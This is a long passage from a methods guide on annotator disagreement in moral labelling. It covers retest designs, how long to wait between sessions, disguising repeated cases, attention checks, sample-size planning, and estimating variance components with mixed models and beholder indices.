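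Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, did run a retest. They chose 50 texts that earlier raters had disagreed about from each of four existing datasets, and had 16 crowdworkers label them twice, two weeks apart. On whether a text was offensive, two different raters agreed 68.3% of the time, and a rater agreed with her own earlier label 74.4% of the time. These labels were much closer to A, where the two figures would be equal, than to B and C, where the second would be 100%. The experiment was small and used only contested texts, so the same may not hold for a whole dataset. Still, someone who had seen only the 68.3% could easily have attributed most of the disagreement to differences in outlook.

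### What to do about a low score

Researchers often take 0.67 as the minimum acceptable kappa, so a project that got 0.16 would probably try to address it, usually by writing clearer guidelines, dropping some of the raters or taking a majority vote. Each remedy suits a different one of the three datasets.

Clearer guidelines would help in B if the raters' fixed views come from reading the question differently. Some may take "wrong" to mean "should be illegal" and others "I would feel guilty". In A, guidelines would help only if raters were wavering because the question was vague, not because they were tired or indifferent. In C, some of the strict raters may just need to know how bad an act must be to count as wrong, but others will have understood the question.

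Guidelines can also raise agreement by changing what the labels measure. An interviewee in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) had worked on a project that coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team chose to code longer passages to increase agreement between raters. A remark about a woman's sexual wishes that came up three times in a passage therefore counted only once, although the interviewee believed that repetition affects listeners. Similarly, if the raters in B understood the question alike and differed morally, a sufficiently detailed rulebook would make them agree, but their labels would then reflect the view of whoever wrote it.

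Dropping raters looks most attractive in C. Removing everyone who gives the same answer throughout leaves only the middle group, whose members agree perfectly, so kappa rises from 0.16 to 1. This is the right choice if the removed raters were clicking without reading, but if they were sincere, the project has discarded 60% of its raters and kept a minority that happens to be unanimous. In A, all raters are alike, and those who look worst were just unlucky. In B, every rater sides with the majority on about 70% of cases, so nobody stands out.

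In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, no rater stood out much either. Over all four tasks, the least consistent rater repeated 67.5% of her labels and the most consistent 81.5%, so removing the worst few would have achieved little. Harvey and colleagues cite research showing that managers of labelling projects often treat all low agreement as error, reject the work of large numbers of raters and refuse to pay them. If the instructions caused the low agreement, new raters will disagree just as much.

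Majority vote suits A because every rater there leans towards "wrong" on the graver cases, and collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to reflect that shared leaning. With three labels per case, the majority falls on the 70% side 78% of the time, and with eleven labels 92% of the time. Those percentages are the same in B and C when different raters, picked at random, label each case. But while the vote in A discards passing variation, in B it overrules the settled view of 30% of the raters on every case, and with enough cases no rater's own views match the majority label on all of them. In C, the majority labels match the middle group's answers exactly, and a user of the finished dataset could not tell that 60% of the raters thought differently.

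The damage in C can be worse if the same three people label everything. In A and B, a panel of three misses the 70% side on about 22% of the cases, scattered through the dataset. In C, there is a 43% chance that at least two of the three are strict or at least two are lenient, in which case the panel gives every case the same majority label. Otherwise its majority label matches the 70% side on every case. The average error rate is the same as in A and B, but a project with one fixed panel has either no errors or errors on half of its cases.

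Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that aggregation by definition keeps only one view per item, when two or more may be plausible. Work by Chew and colleagues supports her, though on a task with no moral content. They analysed a dataset in which four raters judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the raters reviewed the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, but this figure is partly circular because Chew and colleagues used the labels themselves to identify the ambiguous items. However, raters were also less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items. A majority vote would therefore have overruled answers that their own raters still thought were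 sound.

Some projects leave out cases with low agreement, which Plank considers a waste of data. Doing so would accomplish nothing in the three invented datasets, because every case is split 70 to 30 and any cut-off would remove all of them or none.

### What current guidance recommends

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement metrics for language data, notes that high agreement doesn't show that labels are correct and that low agreement doesn't show that they are bad. It recommends reporting the score with a confidence interval and measures of how much the labels for each item vary. It also recommends checking for systematic disagreement between subgroups, giving examples of ambiguous cases, and describing who the raters were and how they were trained.

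Most of this is useful, but none of it would separate A from B, because the scatter of labels is the same in both. A confidence interval shows how far 0.16 might move in another sample, but not what produced it. Comparing subgroups could expose C if, for example, most of the strict raters belonged to one religion. James does not ask for retests, and he cites an earlier version of the paper by Abercrombie and colleagues only as an example of rating on a numerical scale.

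Harvey and colleagues recommend retesting raters as well as measuring agreement between them, and they advise finding the source of a problem before acting on it. They hope this will distinguish ambiguous instructions from subjective judgments. That works only if ambiguity makes raters change their answers on retest instead of settling on one reading. Abercrombie and colleagues propose a two-by-two scheme that infers the causes of disagreement from how well raters agree with each other and with their own earlier labels, but their experiment failed to validate it.

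Researchers still very rarely retest raters on the same items. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation.

There is a defensible reason for neglecting retests. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, ranks evidence that different people reproduce the same labels above evidence that one person's labels are stable. This makes sense when agreement is high. If each rater's chance of giving each answer stays the same and her two answers are independent, then retest agreement, averaged over raters, can't be lower than agreement between raters, because people who answer erratically don't agree with one another either. So if two raters match 95% of the time, retest agreement must be between 95% and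 100%, and asking everyone again would reveal little. But it could be anywhere from 58% to 100% if they match only 58% of the time. Moral cases that divide people are the most likely to produce such low agreement.

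## Planning a study with repeated cases and several raters

Few labelling projects can have every rater judge every case again. A planner has to decide which cases to repeat, how many raters to recruit, how long to wait between rounds, and how to keep raters from copying their earlier answers.

### What to repeat

In a small study, every rater can judge every case twice, which produces the balanced data that the mean-square formulas require. A project with 20,000 posts to label can instead use an *anchor set* of a few dozen cases that every rater judges once and then again later. Each of the other posts gets two or three labels from whichever raters are available. The anchor set serves as the auxiliary study that Brennan suggests, run as part of the main labeling job.

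The anchor cases need to resemble the rest of the dataset, especially in how contested they are. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants almost never changed their answers to uncontested choices between kidney patients, but they changed their answers to contested ones fairly often. An anchor set of only contested cases will therefore overstate the noise in an ordinary dataset, while a set with no contested cases will understate it and contain few stable differences between raters to measure.

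The anchor set should include both contested and uncontested cases, and the planner should note how common each is in the whole job. Suppose the residual variance s²e is 1.2 squared scale points for contested cases and 0.3 for uncontested ones. An anchor set with equal numbers of each gives an average of 0.75. If only a tenth of the job's cases are contested, the correct average is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.39. Including extra contested cases is fine if the analyst reweights the results to match the proportions in the whole job.

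It is hard to guess which cases will divide people. The kidney researchers' first study included three choices they expected to be controversial, but in two of them at least 75% of the answers favoured the same patient. The later study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, took its repeated choices from a pilot. The pilot labels shouldn't double as the first round of the main study. Some cases look contested in a pilot only because several raters happened to make mistakes, and those cases will look less contested in the next round. Abercrombie and colleagues avoided this problem by using other people's labels to choose the texts and then collecting new labels for both rounds.

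If only some raters will do the retest, the planner should choose them at random. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) had people estimate how likely it was that an image came from a video of an event such as a wedding. Five months later they invited the six people who had labelled the most images to label some of them again, and five accepted. The correlation between a person's old and new scores averaged 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different people. But the busiest raters are probably more practised and more willing, so the correlation for a typical rater retested this way may be lower than 0.79.

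### How many raters, cases and repeats

The most useful guidance on sample sizes comes from research on beauty. Psychologists at Princeton University tested variance component analysis on three kinds of picture for which they could predict the correct result. Between 40 and 44 people rated the beauty of 50 pictures of each kind from 1 to 7, then rated them all again.

| Pictures | Average correlation between a rater's two ratings | Average correlation between raters | Variance components |
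|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 | Cases, raters and rater-by-case all sizeable |
| Computer-generated objects | 0.49 | 0.00 | Raters and rater-by-case large, cases near zero |
| Random coloured squares | 0.07 | 0.00 | Raters only |

The analysis gave sensible results for all three, finding shared taste in faces, purely personal taste in objects, and neither in the coloured squares. People rated the squares almost at random, yet the rater component was still fairly large, presumably because each person favoured some part of the scale. So a large difference between raters' average moral labels isn't evidence that they were judging the cases at all.

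The psychologists then simulated 356,400 datasets, with 20 to 100 raters, 10 to 60 pictures and two ratings of each picture by each rater. Estimates became more precise up to about 60 raters and 30 pictures, and improved little after that. Ten pictures were too few, even with 100 raters. That design used 2,000 labels but estimated raters' consistency only about as precisely as a design with 20 raters and 20 pictures, which used 800.

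For moral labels, 60 raters and 30 cases are best treated as a minimum. The simulation used nine-point ratings, and yes-or-no labels will need larger numbers because they contain less information. The simulation also left out overall shifts in a rater's ratings from one session to the next, so the results don't show how many sessions are needed to estimate the rater-by-occasion component, s²ro.

A rule of thumb explains why extra repeats help with some components and not others. If the effects follow a bell curve, the standard error of an estimated variance is at least about √(2/d) of its size, where d is the degrees of freedom. For 60 raters and 30 cases, this gives the following lower limits:

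| Component | Two sessions | Six sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, s²c | 26% | 26% |
| Raters, s²r | 18% | 18% |
| Rater-by-case, s²cr | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Rater-by-occasion, s²ro | 18% | 8% |
| Residual, s²e | 3.4% | 1.5% |

A study with sixty raters samples sixty levels of severity. Asking each rater more often measures those levels better, but it doesn't show how severe a sixty-first rater would be. The same is true of cases. Each extra session does provide new information about moods and slips, so the estimates s²ro and s²e become more precise.

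The actual errors are larger than these limits because the analyst has to subtract one mean square from another. More repeats reduce this extra error for s²cr. If s²cr is 0.5 and s²e is 1, the standard error of s²cr is about 8% of its value with two sessions and 5% with six.

The Princeton psychologists considered two repeats too few. They reanalysed data from 19 students who had each rated 66 faces ten times. Either shared or personal taste could seem more important, depending on which two rounds they used, and the estimates settled only after about six rounds. But with just 19 raters, momentary noise could not average out much. A planner with 60 raters can reasonably choose two or three sessions, provided the report gives confidence intervals.

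### How long to wait

Raters may repeat remembered answers if the second session comes too soon, and some may have changed their minds if it comes too late. Published work offers few examples to follow. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found reporting raters' agreement with themselves, 15 gave too little information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated the items in the same session.

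Two of the papers measured the effect of the interval. Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, had people link the words of Chinese sentences to their English translations. Agreement with their own earlier work was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers rate how positive or negative words and phrases were on a nine-point scale, with 180 of the terms presented twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, by 1.27 points on average, and differences became more common as the gap grew.

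Raters' consistency could fall because they forget their earlier answers, which favors a longer wait between repeats, or because they change their views, which favors a shorter one. People seldom have convictions about word alignment, so raters in that task more likely forgot their answers or some of the rules. Moral labels could change for either reason.

Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, tried to measure recall directly by asking people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. Sixty per cent succeeded, but many of them would have given that answer again anyway. By comparing people who said they remembered with people who said they didn't, the researchers estimated the share due to memory at 17%. The true share could be lower, since people with firm opinions may be more likely both to remember an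 answer and to give it again. A one-minute task designed to disrupt memory, judging whether sentences were grammatical, made no difference.

Memory fades over a few weeks. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite a Dutch study in which about 70% of people correctly repeated an answer after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. Their own respondents, members of a German survey panel, tried to recall answers from four months earlier. Some succeeded, but far fewer than in studies with a gap of minutes, and those who failed were usually only one point off on an 11-point scale. People remembered extreme answers more often. In moral labelling, a rater's labels for cases they find outrageous may therefore seem more stable than they are.

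The effect of recall on the variance components depends on how much it shrinks the differences between repeated labels. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, estimated this for ratings of pictures. Fifty people rated the beauty of 75 photographs on a seven-point scale, with each photograph paired with a first name, such as Rose or Fred. In one later round they rated the photographs again, and in another they saw only the names and rated the pictures from memory. The analysis included only the pictures that people could match to the right name.

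The researchers assumed that a repeated rating combines a memory with a fresh impression and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Reliability here is 1 divided by the variance, so

1/σ²(fresh) = 1/σ²(repeat) − 1/σ²(memory)

Each σ is the standard deviation of the change from the first rating. The value was 0.91 for repeated ratings and 2.23 for ratings from memory (after a correction for lucky guesses), which gives 1.00 for fresh impressions. Pombo and colleagues describe the effect as a 10% increase in variance, but the standard deviation rises by 10% and the variance by about 20%, from 0.83 to 1.00.

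The effect was somewhat larger for sets of nine pictures, and very large when people rated a single picture twice in a row. In that last condition, the standard deviation was 0.24, compared with an estimated 0.52 without memory.

For moral labels, a 20% correction would raise s²e from 0.50 to 0.60 and lower s²cr by 0.10. Applying it mechanically would be a mistake, because it comes from photographs rated twice in one sitting. Seeing a photograph again may bring back the old rating better than a name does, in which case the true effect is larger. The effect may also be larger for memorable stories.

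Two weeks is a reasonable default interval between repeats, and Abercrombie and colleagues chose it too, but no study shows that it is the best one for moral cases. A month is safer for vivid stories, unless the topic is in the news and opinions are likely to change. A large project can measure the effect of the interval by randomly assigning raters to return after one week or four. Either way, it should record the date of every label, because raters often come back late.

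### Disguising the repeats

The simplest way to disguise repeated cases is to surround them with many others. Pombo and colleagues found much less recall with nine pictures than with one, but more time also passed between the ratings, so they couldn't tell whether the number of pictures or the delay mattered. In a labelling job, ordinary cases can surround the repeated ones at no extra cost.

Planners can also change how a case looks without changing its content, by swapping the patients' positions and reordering their features, as in both kidney studies. A rater who habitually chooses the left-hand patient will look inconsistent if the positions change between presentations, but will seem to hold a stable opinion if they stay the same. Recording the positions each time lets the analyst estimate this habit separately.

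Stories are riskier to disguise. A planner might replace the nurse with a doctor in the story about lying to the dead man's family. A rater who thinks that doctors have a stricter duty of honesty will judge the second version more harshly, and the analysis will count the difference as occasion noise even though her view hasn't changed. Even a new first name can suggest a different age, sex or ethnic group.

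As a precaution, researchers can show each version to a separate group of raters and compare the averages. Similar averages are reassuring but not conclusive, because some raters may be harsher on the doctor and others on the nurse, which would leave the averages similar. Researchers can also repeat some stories word for word. If labels change more often for the disguised stories than for the identical ones, either the disguise altered the case or the identical wording helped raters remember their earlier labels. The larger the gap, the less likely the memory explanation becomes.

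The cases should also appear in a new order each time, because keeping one order would hide noise that affects ordinary labels. Pombo and colleagues found that reordering had no clear effect on the consistency of ratings when the pictures were varied. When all 75 pictures showed the same model in the same outfit, reordering raised the standard deviation of the changes in ratings from 1.13 to 1.20, which increased the variance by about 13%. Ratings of similar pictures also shifted towards the previous rating. Moral cases written from a template, such as pairs of kidney patients, are similar in much the same way.

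Researchers can do all of this without deceiving the raters. They can tell raters that some cases may come back and ask them to answer as they see the case now. Rettig and Struminskaya describe an experiment in which telling people either to reuse their earlier answers or not to reuse them had a negligible effect on retest reliability after 17 to 25 days.

### Repeats within and across sessions

Repeating all the anchor cases in a later session provides most of the information. Also repeating a few within each session, as in the kidney study, shows how much of the residual is momentary.

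Suppose that when raters score the same case twice within a session, half the variance of the changes in their scores is 0.3 squared scale points. Between sessions, it is 0.5 after the analyst removes each rater's average shift. The extra 0.2 is variation that lasts for a session but affects only particular cases. For example, a rater who has just visited her father in hospital might judge the nurse's lie differently all evening but judge the other cases as usual.

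Recall distorts this comparison because it is strongest within a session. If it has lowered the 0.3 from a true value of 0.36, the true difference is 0.14, not 0.2. A case's two appearances should therefore be as far apart as the session allows, for instance one in the first third and one in the last. The main analysis is easiest with only each case's first label from each session, which keeps the data balanced. The second labels can be set aside for this comparison.

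### Inattention and dropout

Some raters click without reading, so most studies include attention checks to catch them. A check needs an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's moral views. For example, one patient in the earlier kidney study would lose a decade of life by getting the transplant, so nobody paying attention would choose that patient.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad rated some terms themselves and discarded all the work of any worker who scored below 70% on them. This is fairly safe for the sentiment of single words, but with moral cases it would remove people who disagree with the researchers and shrink the differences under study. Sanders and colleagues expected sincere disagreement about their images, so they looked for plain mistakes instead of comparing raters with a reference answer. One such mistake was giving a completely black image more than a 5% chance of showing the event.

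A study should treat raters who fail checks the same way as the labelling job its estimates are meant to describe. If the job will keep everyone's work, the study should keep everyone too, since careless answers are part of the noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* excluded the 183 of its 1,410 participants who failed at least one check, while the earlier kidney study discarded only the sessions in which someone failed.

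No rule for dropping raters should use their answers to the repeated cases. Suppose every rater has a 20% chance of changing her answer to any yes-or-no case. Each judges ten cases twice, and the project drops anyone who changes three or more answers. It will drop about 32% of raters by chance. Among those who remain, the share of changed answers (the flip rate) is about 13%, so occasion noise looks much lower than it is. If the remaining raters judged ten new cases twice, they would change 20% of their answers on average.

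Excluding answers by response time can introduce the same bias. In the earlier kidney study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds against 6 for the rest. A minimum time would not have removed these answers, but a rule that discards very slow answers removes unstable ones more often than stable ones. The researchers discarded answers more than three standard deviations from the mean time, which may have made people look slightly more consistent than they were.

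Dropout is harder to control. Abercrombie and colleagues began with 30 raters, and 16 finished. In the two experiments of the earlier kidney study, 17 of 30 and 29 of 82 participants answered every question. Paying for completion may help. The panel that Rettig and Struminskaya used pays 4 euros per survey, plus a 10-euro bonus to members who complete all six in a year.

Some raters will drop out after the first session. If that session repeats some cases, the analyst can check whether careless raters are more likely to drop out by comparing the consistency of those who left with that of those who stayed.

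### A sample plan

The plan below is for a project in which 60 raters should finish two sessions, two weeks apart. The project recruits 120 raters, on the assumption that half of those who start will return. The anchor set has 30 cases, ten of which divided opinion in a pilot. Six of the 30 appear twice in each session. Every rater also labels 24 ordinary cases per session, for which the project needs labels anyway.

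| Type of label | Per rater, per session | Session 1 (120 raters) | Session 2 (60 raters) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor cases, first appearance | 30 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Anchor cases repeated within the session | 6 | 720 | 360 | 1,080 |
| Ordinary cases | 24 | 2,880 | 1,440 | 4,320 |
| All labels | 60 | 7,200 | 3,600 | 10,800 |

Two attention checks per session add 360 answers. The 4,320 ordinary labels are enough to give 1,440 cases three labels each, so the study itself adds the other 6,480 labels. Raters who leave after the first session still contribute to the estimates for cases and to the comparison between those who left and those who stayed. A third session would add at most 3,600 labels and is worthwhile if the project wants to separate lasting changes of view from occasion noise.

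A project with a third of this budget could recruit 60 raters and aim for 30 to finish, using 20 anchor cases with four of them repeated within each session. This requires 2,160 labels beyond the ordinary ones. The smallest possible standard error rises from 26% to 32% for the case component and from 18% to 26% for the rater component. Researchers can then use their first estimates to work out whether adding raters, cases or repeats would help most.

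Analysts can check for signs of the most common faults in such designs, ideally in a pilot, while there is still time to change the plan.

| Fault | Signs in the data |
|---|---|
| Raters recall their earlier answers | Repeats a few cases apart match much more often than repeats far apart in the same session; second answers are unusually fast |
| Something happened between sessions | Most raters' labels for the same cases move in the same direction |
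| The disguise changed the case | Separate groups who each see one version give different averages; disguised repeats change more than identical ones, even after a month |
| Raters favour one side of the screen | Choices lean left or right whichever option is there |
| The anchor set is more contested than the job | First-round labels scatter more widely on anchor cases than on ordinary ones |
| There are too few cases | Leaving out one or two cases changes the case component substantially |
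| Raters aren't reading | Labels change often even on uncontested cases; the rater component is large while the case and rater-by-case components are near zero |
| Careless raters dropped out | In the first session, those who later left were less consistent than those who stayed |
| The project excluded raters for inconsistency | The flip rate is low on the cases used for the exclusion and higher when the same raters judge new cases twice |
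| Raters were still learning the scale | Early labels in the first session scatter more than later ones, or sit at a different level |

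## Estimating the components from graded ratings

In an invented study, 60 raters complete two sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, every rater scores the same 30 acts from 1 to 7 for how wrong they are, which gives 3,600 labels.

The averages for the 30 cases have a variance of 1.224, and each covers 120 labels, so the mean square for cases is 120 × 1.224 = 146.9. The raters' averages have a variance of 0.348, and each covers 60 labels, so the mean square for raters is 60 × 0.348 = 20.9. For the rater-by-case interaction, the analyst averages each rater's two labels for a case and subtracts the value predicted from the rater's and the case's averages. The remainders have a variance of 1.45, and doubling it gives a mean square of 2.9. The squared difference between a rater's two labels for a case averages 2.2 over all 1,800 pairs, and half of that, 1.1, is the residual mean square.

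| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 146.9 | (146.9 − 2.9) / 120 | s²c = 1.2 | 34% |
| Raters | 20.9 | (20.9 − 2.9) / 60 | s²r = 0.3 | 9% |
| Rater by case | 2.9 | (2.9 − 1.1) / 2 | s²cr = 0.9 | 26% |
| Residual | 1.1 | 1.1 | s²e = 1.1 | 31% |
| Total | | | 3.5 | 100% |

Taking square roots converts these variances to points on the scale. A typical rater's general level is about half a point from the average (√0.3 ≈ 0.55), and her settled view of a particular case differs by almost a point (√0.9 ≈ 0.95) from what her general level and the case's average would predict. A single label is typically about a point from her long-run answer for that case (√1.1 ≈ 1.05). Different people's labels for one case have a variance of 0.3 + 0.9 + 1.1 = 2.3, of which slightly more than half, 1.2, comes from stable differences between raters.

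If the study had stopped after the first session, it would have estimated the last two components as a single figure of 2.0, or 57% of the total variance. Most software labels this figure "residual". A reader who took that label literally would dismiss all of it as noise, even though nearly half of it comes from views the raters still held two weeks later.

### What a retest correlation measures

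Many studies that ask people twice report a retest correlation instead of variance components. "Retest correlation" can refer to several quantities, which range from 0.52 to 0.99 in this example.

| What the analyst correlates | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First and second labels for one case, across raters | (s²r + s²cr) / (s²r + s²cr + s²e) | 1.2 / 2.3 = 0.52 |
| First and second labels from one rater, across cases | (s²c + s²cr) / (s²c + s²cr + s²e) | 2.1 / 3.2 = 0.66 |
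| First and second labels, all raters and cases pooled | (s²c + s²r + s²cr) / total | 2.4 / 3.5 = 0.69 |
| Case averages over all 60 raters, session 1 with session 2 | (s²c + s²cr/60) / (s²c + s²cr/60 + s²e/60) | 0.99 |
| Two raters' labels, all pairs and cases pooled | s²c / total | 1.2 / 3.5 = 0.34 |
| Two raters' labels, one pair at a time, across cases | s²c / (s²c + s²cr + s²e) | 1.2 / 3.2 = 0.38 |

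The single-case correlation of 0.52 measures how far differences between people's answers to a case would last. The pooled figure of 0.69 also counts differences between cases as consistency. If the project added some trivial faults and some atrocities, so that s²c doubled to 2.4, the pooled correlation would rise to 3.6 / 4.7, or 0.77, although the raters would be no steadier than before. The single-case correlation would stay at 0.52. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* correlates people's answers dilemma by dilemma, so 0.52 is the figure to compare with its average of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas.

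The 0.99 for case averages means only that passing departures cancel out over 60 people, not that individual raters are consistent.

An analyst who compares how well raters agree with themselves and with each other has to calculate both figures in the same way. When both are pooled, the gap is (2.4 − 1.2) / 3.5 = 0.34, the share of the variance due to stable differences between raters. Subtracting the pooled 0.34 for two raters from the single-case self-agreement of 0.52 would give 0.18, about half that share.

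### Fitting a mixed model

The subtractions in the first table need complete data. When some raters miss a session or skip cases, analysts fit a *mixed model*, a regression in which cases, raters and their combinations each have a variance to be estimated. In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, a suitable model is

`rating ~ session + (1 | case) + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:case) + (1 | rater:session) + (1 | case:session)`

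The term `(1 | rater)` gives each rater her own departure from the average, and the program estimates the variance of these departures, s²r. The term `(1 | rater:case)` does the same for s²cr and `(1 | rater:session)` for s²ro. The program adds the residual automatically. The last term in the formula captures changes in most raters' view of one case between sessions, such as those caused by a news story. Two sessions are too few to estimate a variance from, so the formula includes a shift in all labels between sessions outside the brackets, as a difference between two averages. If some cases also come up twice within a session, adding `(1 | rater:case:session)` separates reactions that last a whole session from momentary slips.

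The rater-by-session term affects the estimates even when the data are complete. Suppose that in the invented study, comparing each rater's two session averages gives a mean square of 4.0, which leaves 1.0 for the residual. Then s²ro is (4.0 − 1.0) / 30 = 0.1, and the formulas that allow for sessions give s²r = 0.25, s²cr = 0.95 and s²e = 1.0, instead of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1. These corrections are small, but they would be larger if mood had a stronger effect on the ratings.

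Programs usually estimate the variances by *restricted maximum likelihood*, or REML. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the variances that make the observed labels most probable, but it treats the estimated average as the true one. This makes the variances slightly too small, just as dividing by n instead of n − 1 does for a sample variance. In the example, maximum likelihood would put s²c at about 1.16 instead of 1.2. REML avoids this by using only contrasts between labels that don't depend on the average. With complete data and no negative estimates, it gives the same answers as subtracting mean squares. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used both methods on ratings of pictures and got nearly the same components.

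Labels from raters who never came back contain no information about occasion noise, but REML can still use them to help estimate the case component. It can't correct for careless raters dropping out, because it estimates the residual only from raters who returned.

### Estimates at or below zero

The estimate of a variance component can be negative, even though a true variance can't, because it is calculated from the difference between two mean squares. If the interaction mean square had been 1.05 and the residual 1.10, the estimate of s²cr would have been −0.025. Negative estimates often occur by chance when the true component is small.

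Analysts who subtract mean squares usually report a negative variance estimate as zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, set such estimates to zero before calculating its reliability coefficients. Lin kept the negative values while solving for the remaining components and changed them to zero only in the report. Lin's order is better, because replacing a negative value early alters every component calculated from it. REML programs generally don't let estimates fall below zero, and lme4 gives a "singular fit" warning when an estimate reaches that limit.

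In a small study, an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the component is absent. The upper end of the estimate's interval is more useful than the zero. Researchers who pool several studies should use the original negative estimates where they have them, because replacing them with zeros raises the average.

A clearly negative estimate in a large study suggests that the model is wrong for the task. Suppose the instructions required every rater to use each point of the scale equally often. All raters would then have the same average, the mean square for raters would be zero, and the formula would give s²r = (0 − 2.9) / 60, or about −0.05. The raters might still differ greatly in severity, but they couldn't show it in their ratings.

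### How precise the estimates are

If the effects are normally distributed, the approximate 95% intervals for the invented study are 0.75 to 2.2 for s²c, 0.20 to 0.47 for s²r, 0.80 to 1.00 for s²cr and 1.03 to 1.17 for s²e. The interval for cases is by far the widest, and it extends 1.0 above the estimate but 0.45 below it.

Leder and colleagues reported no intervals, arguing that estimated variances are rarely normally distributed and that a standard error would therefore mislead. That is a good reason to avoid a symmetrical interval such as "1.2 ± 0.3", but other kinds of interval can be asymmetrical.

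One way to get an interval for each component is the *parametric bootstrap*, which Lavan and Sutherland used for their ratings of voices and faces. The computer draws new effects for raters, cases and every other component from normal distributions with the estimated variances, adds them up into an artificial dataset and fits the model again. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results for each component forms its interval. The same simulations also give intervals for shares and ratios, which are awkward to calculate with formulas.

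Resampling the real labels is easy to get wrong. Drawing individual labels at random separates the paired first and repeat labels that the retest relies on. Drawing whole raters keeps the pairs together, but every artificial dataset then contains the same 30 cases, so the interval for s²c omits its main source of error, the chance selection of cases for the study.

In a Bayesian fit, the analyst states how large each standard deviation might plausibly be (the prior), and the program combines this with the data to produce a probability distribution over the possible values (the posterior). The posterior excludes negative variances, and the analyst can use it to calculate, for example, the probability that s²cr is larger than s²c. With few raters or sessions, the prior strongly influences the result, so it is worth refitting the model with a wider prior and reporting whether the conclusion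 changes.

### Private and shared taste

Psychologists who study beauty developed much of the practice described here, because they wanted to know how far judgments of beauty depend on the individual. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argued that experts on facial attractiveness had misread Cronbach's alpha. They had concluded from high alphas that standards of beauty are largely shared, but alpha measures the reliability of the average over all raters and rises with the number of raters. In a study by Leder and colleagues, alpha for abstract paintings was 0.92 even though the ratings of any two people correlated at only about 0.2.

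Hönekopp proposed two *beholder indices*, which give the part of the stable variance that comes from private taste:

bi₁ = s²cr / (s²cr + s²c)

bi₂ = (s²cr + s²r) / (s²cr + s²r + s²c)

bi₁ leaves out differences in the raters' general levels, assuming they only reflect how people use the scale, while bi₂ counts them as private taste. For the invented wrongness ratings, bi₁ is 0.9 / 2.1 = 0.43 and bi₂ is 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.50. Given the uncertainty about s²c alone, bi₁ could be anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.54, so we couldn't tell from this study whether shared or private views matter more.

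In three experiments with different faces and raters, Hönekopp found private taste about as powerful as shared taste. Leder and colleagues applied the same method to 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces. Their 95 participants, all women, rated each picture from 1 to 7 and came back a week later to do it again. Half of them gave their own taste, with these results:

| | Abstract paintings | Faces |
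|---|---|---|
| Pictures (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater by picture (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Raters | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Rater by session | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Residual | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| bi₁ | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| bi₂ | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The rater-by-session row is one of the few published estimates of how much a person's ratings drift up or down as a whole from one week to the next. The drift is small, at about 1% of the variance. It is unknown whether it is also small for moral ratings, which mood may affect more strongly.

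The other half of the participants rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. Their bi₁ was lower, at 0.68 for paintings and 0.27 for faces. The wording of a question can therefore change how much raters differ and why. A project that asks "how wrong would most people say this is?" should expect more agreement than one that asks for the rater's own view, and the stable differences that remain will partly reflect what raters believe about other people.

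Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, extended the method to several traits. Ten students per trait rated 200 photographs from 1 to 7, then were asked without warning to rate them all again in the same sitting. One trait, resemblance to the rater's own mother or father, served as a check because strangers have no reason to agree on it. By the index, private taste accounted for about 80% of the stable variance in those ratings, as expected, compared with around 20% or less for gender and age.

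Ratings of how dominant a face looked were in between. Across unfamiliar faces, a rater's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, and two different people's ratings correlated at 0.37. These correlations are close to the 0.66 and 0.38 in the invented moral study, so the two sets of ratings have much the same structure. Of the variance in one rater's dominance ratings, about 37% was shared with other raters, 25% was stable but specific to that rater, and 38% was occasion noise.

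Kramer and colleagues instead squared the 0.37, which gave a shared part of 14%, compared with 45% from the beholder index. They attributed the gap mainly to the difference in methods. The squaring looks like a mistake. A squared correlation shows how well one variable predicts another, but when two people's ratings consist of a common part and separate parts, the unsquared correlation is already the shared fraction of the variance. The 14% is also a fraction of all the variance, including noise, whereas the index excludes noise. Dividing 0.37 by 0.62 removes the noise and gives a shared part of 60%.

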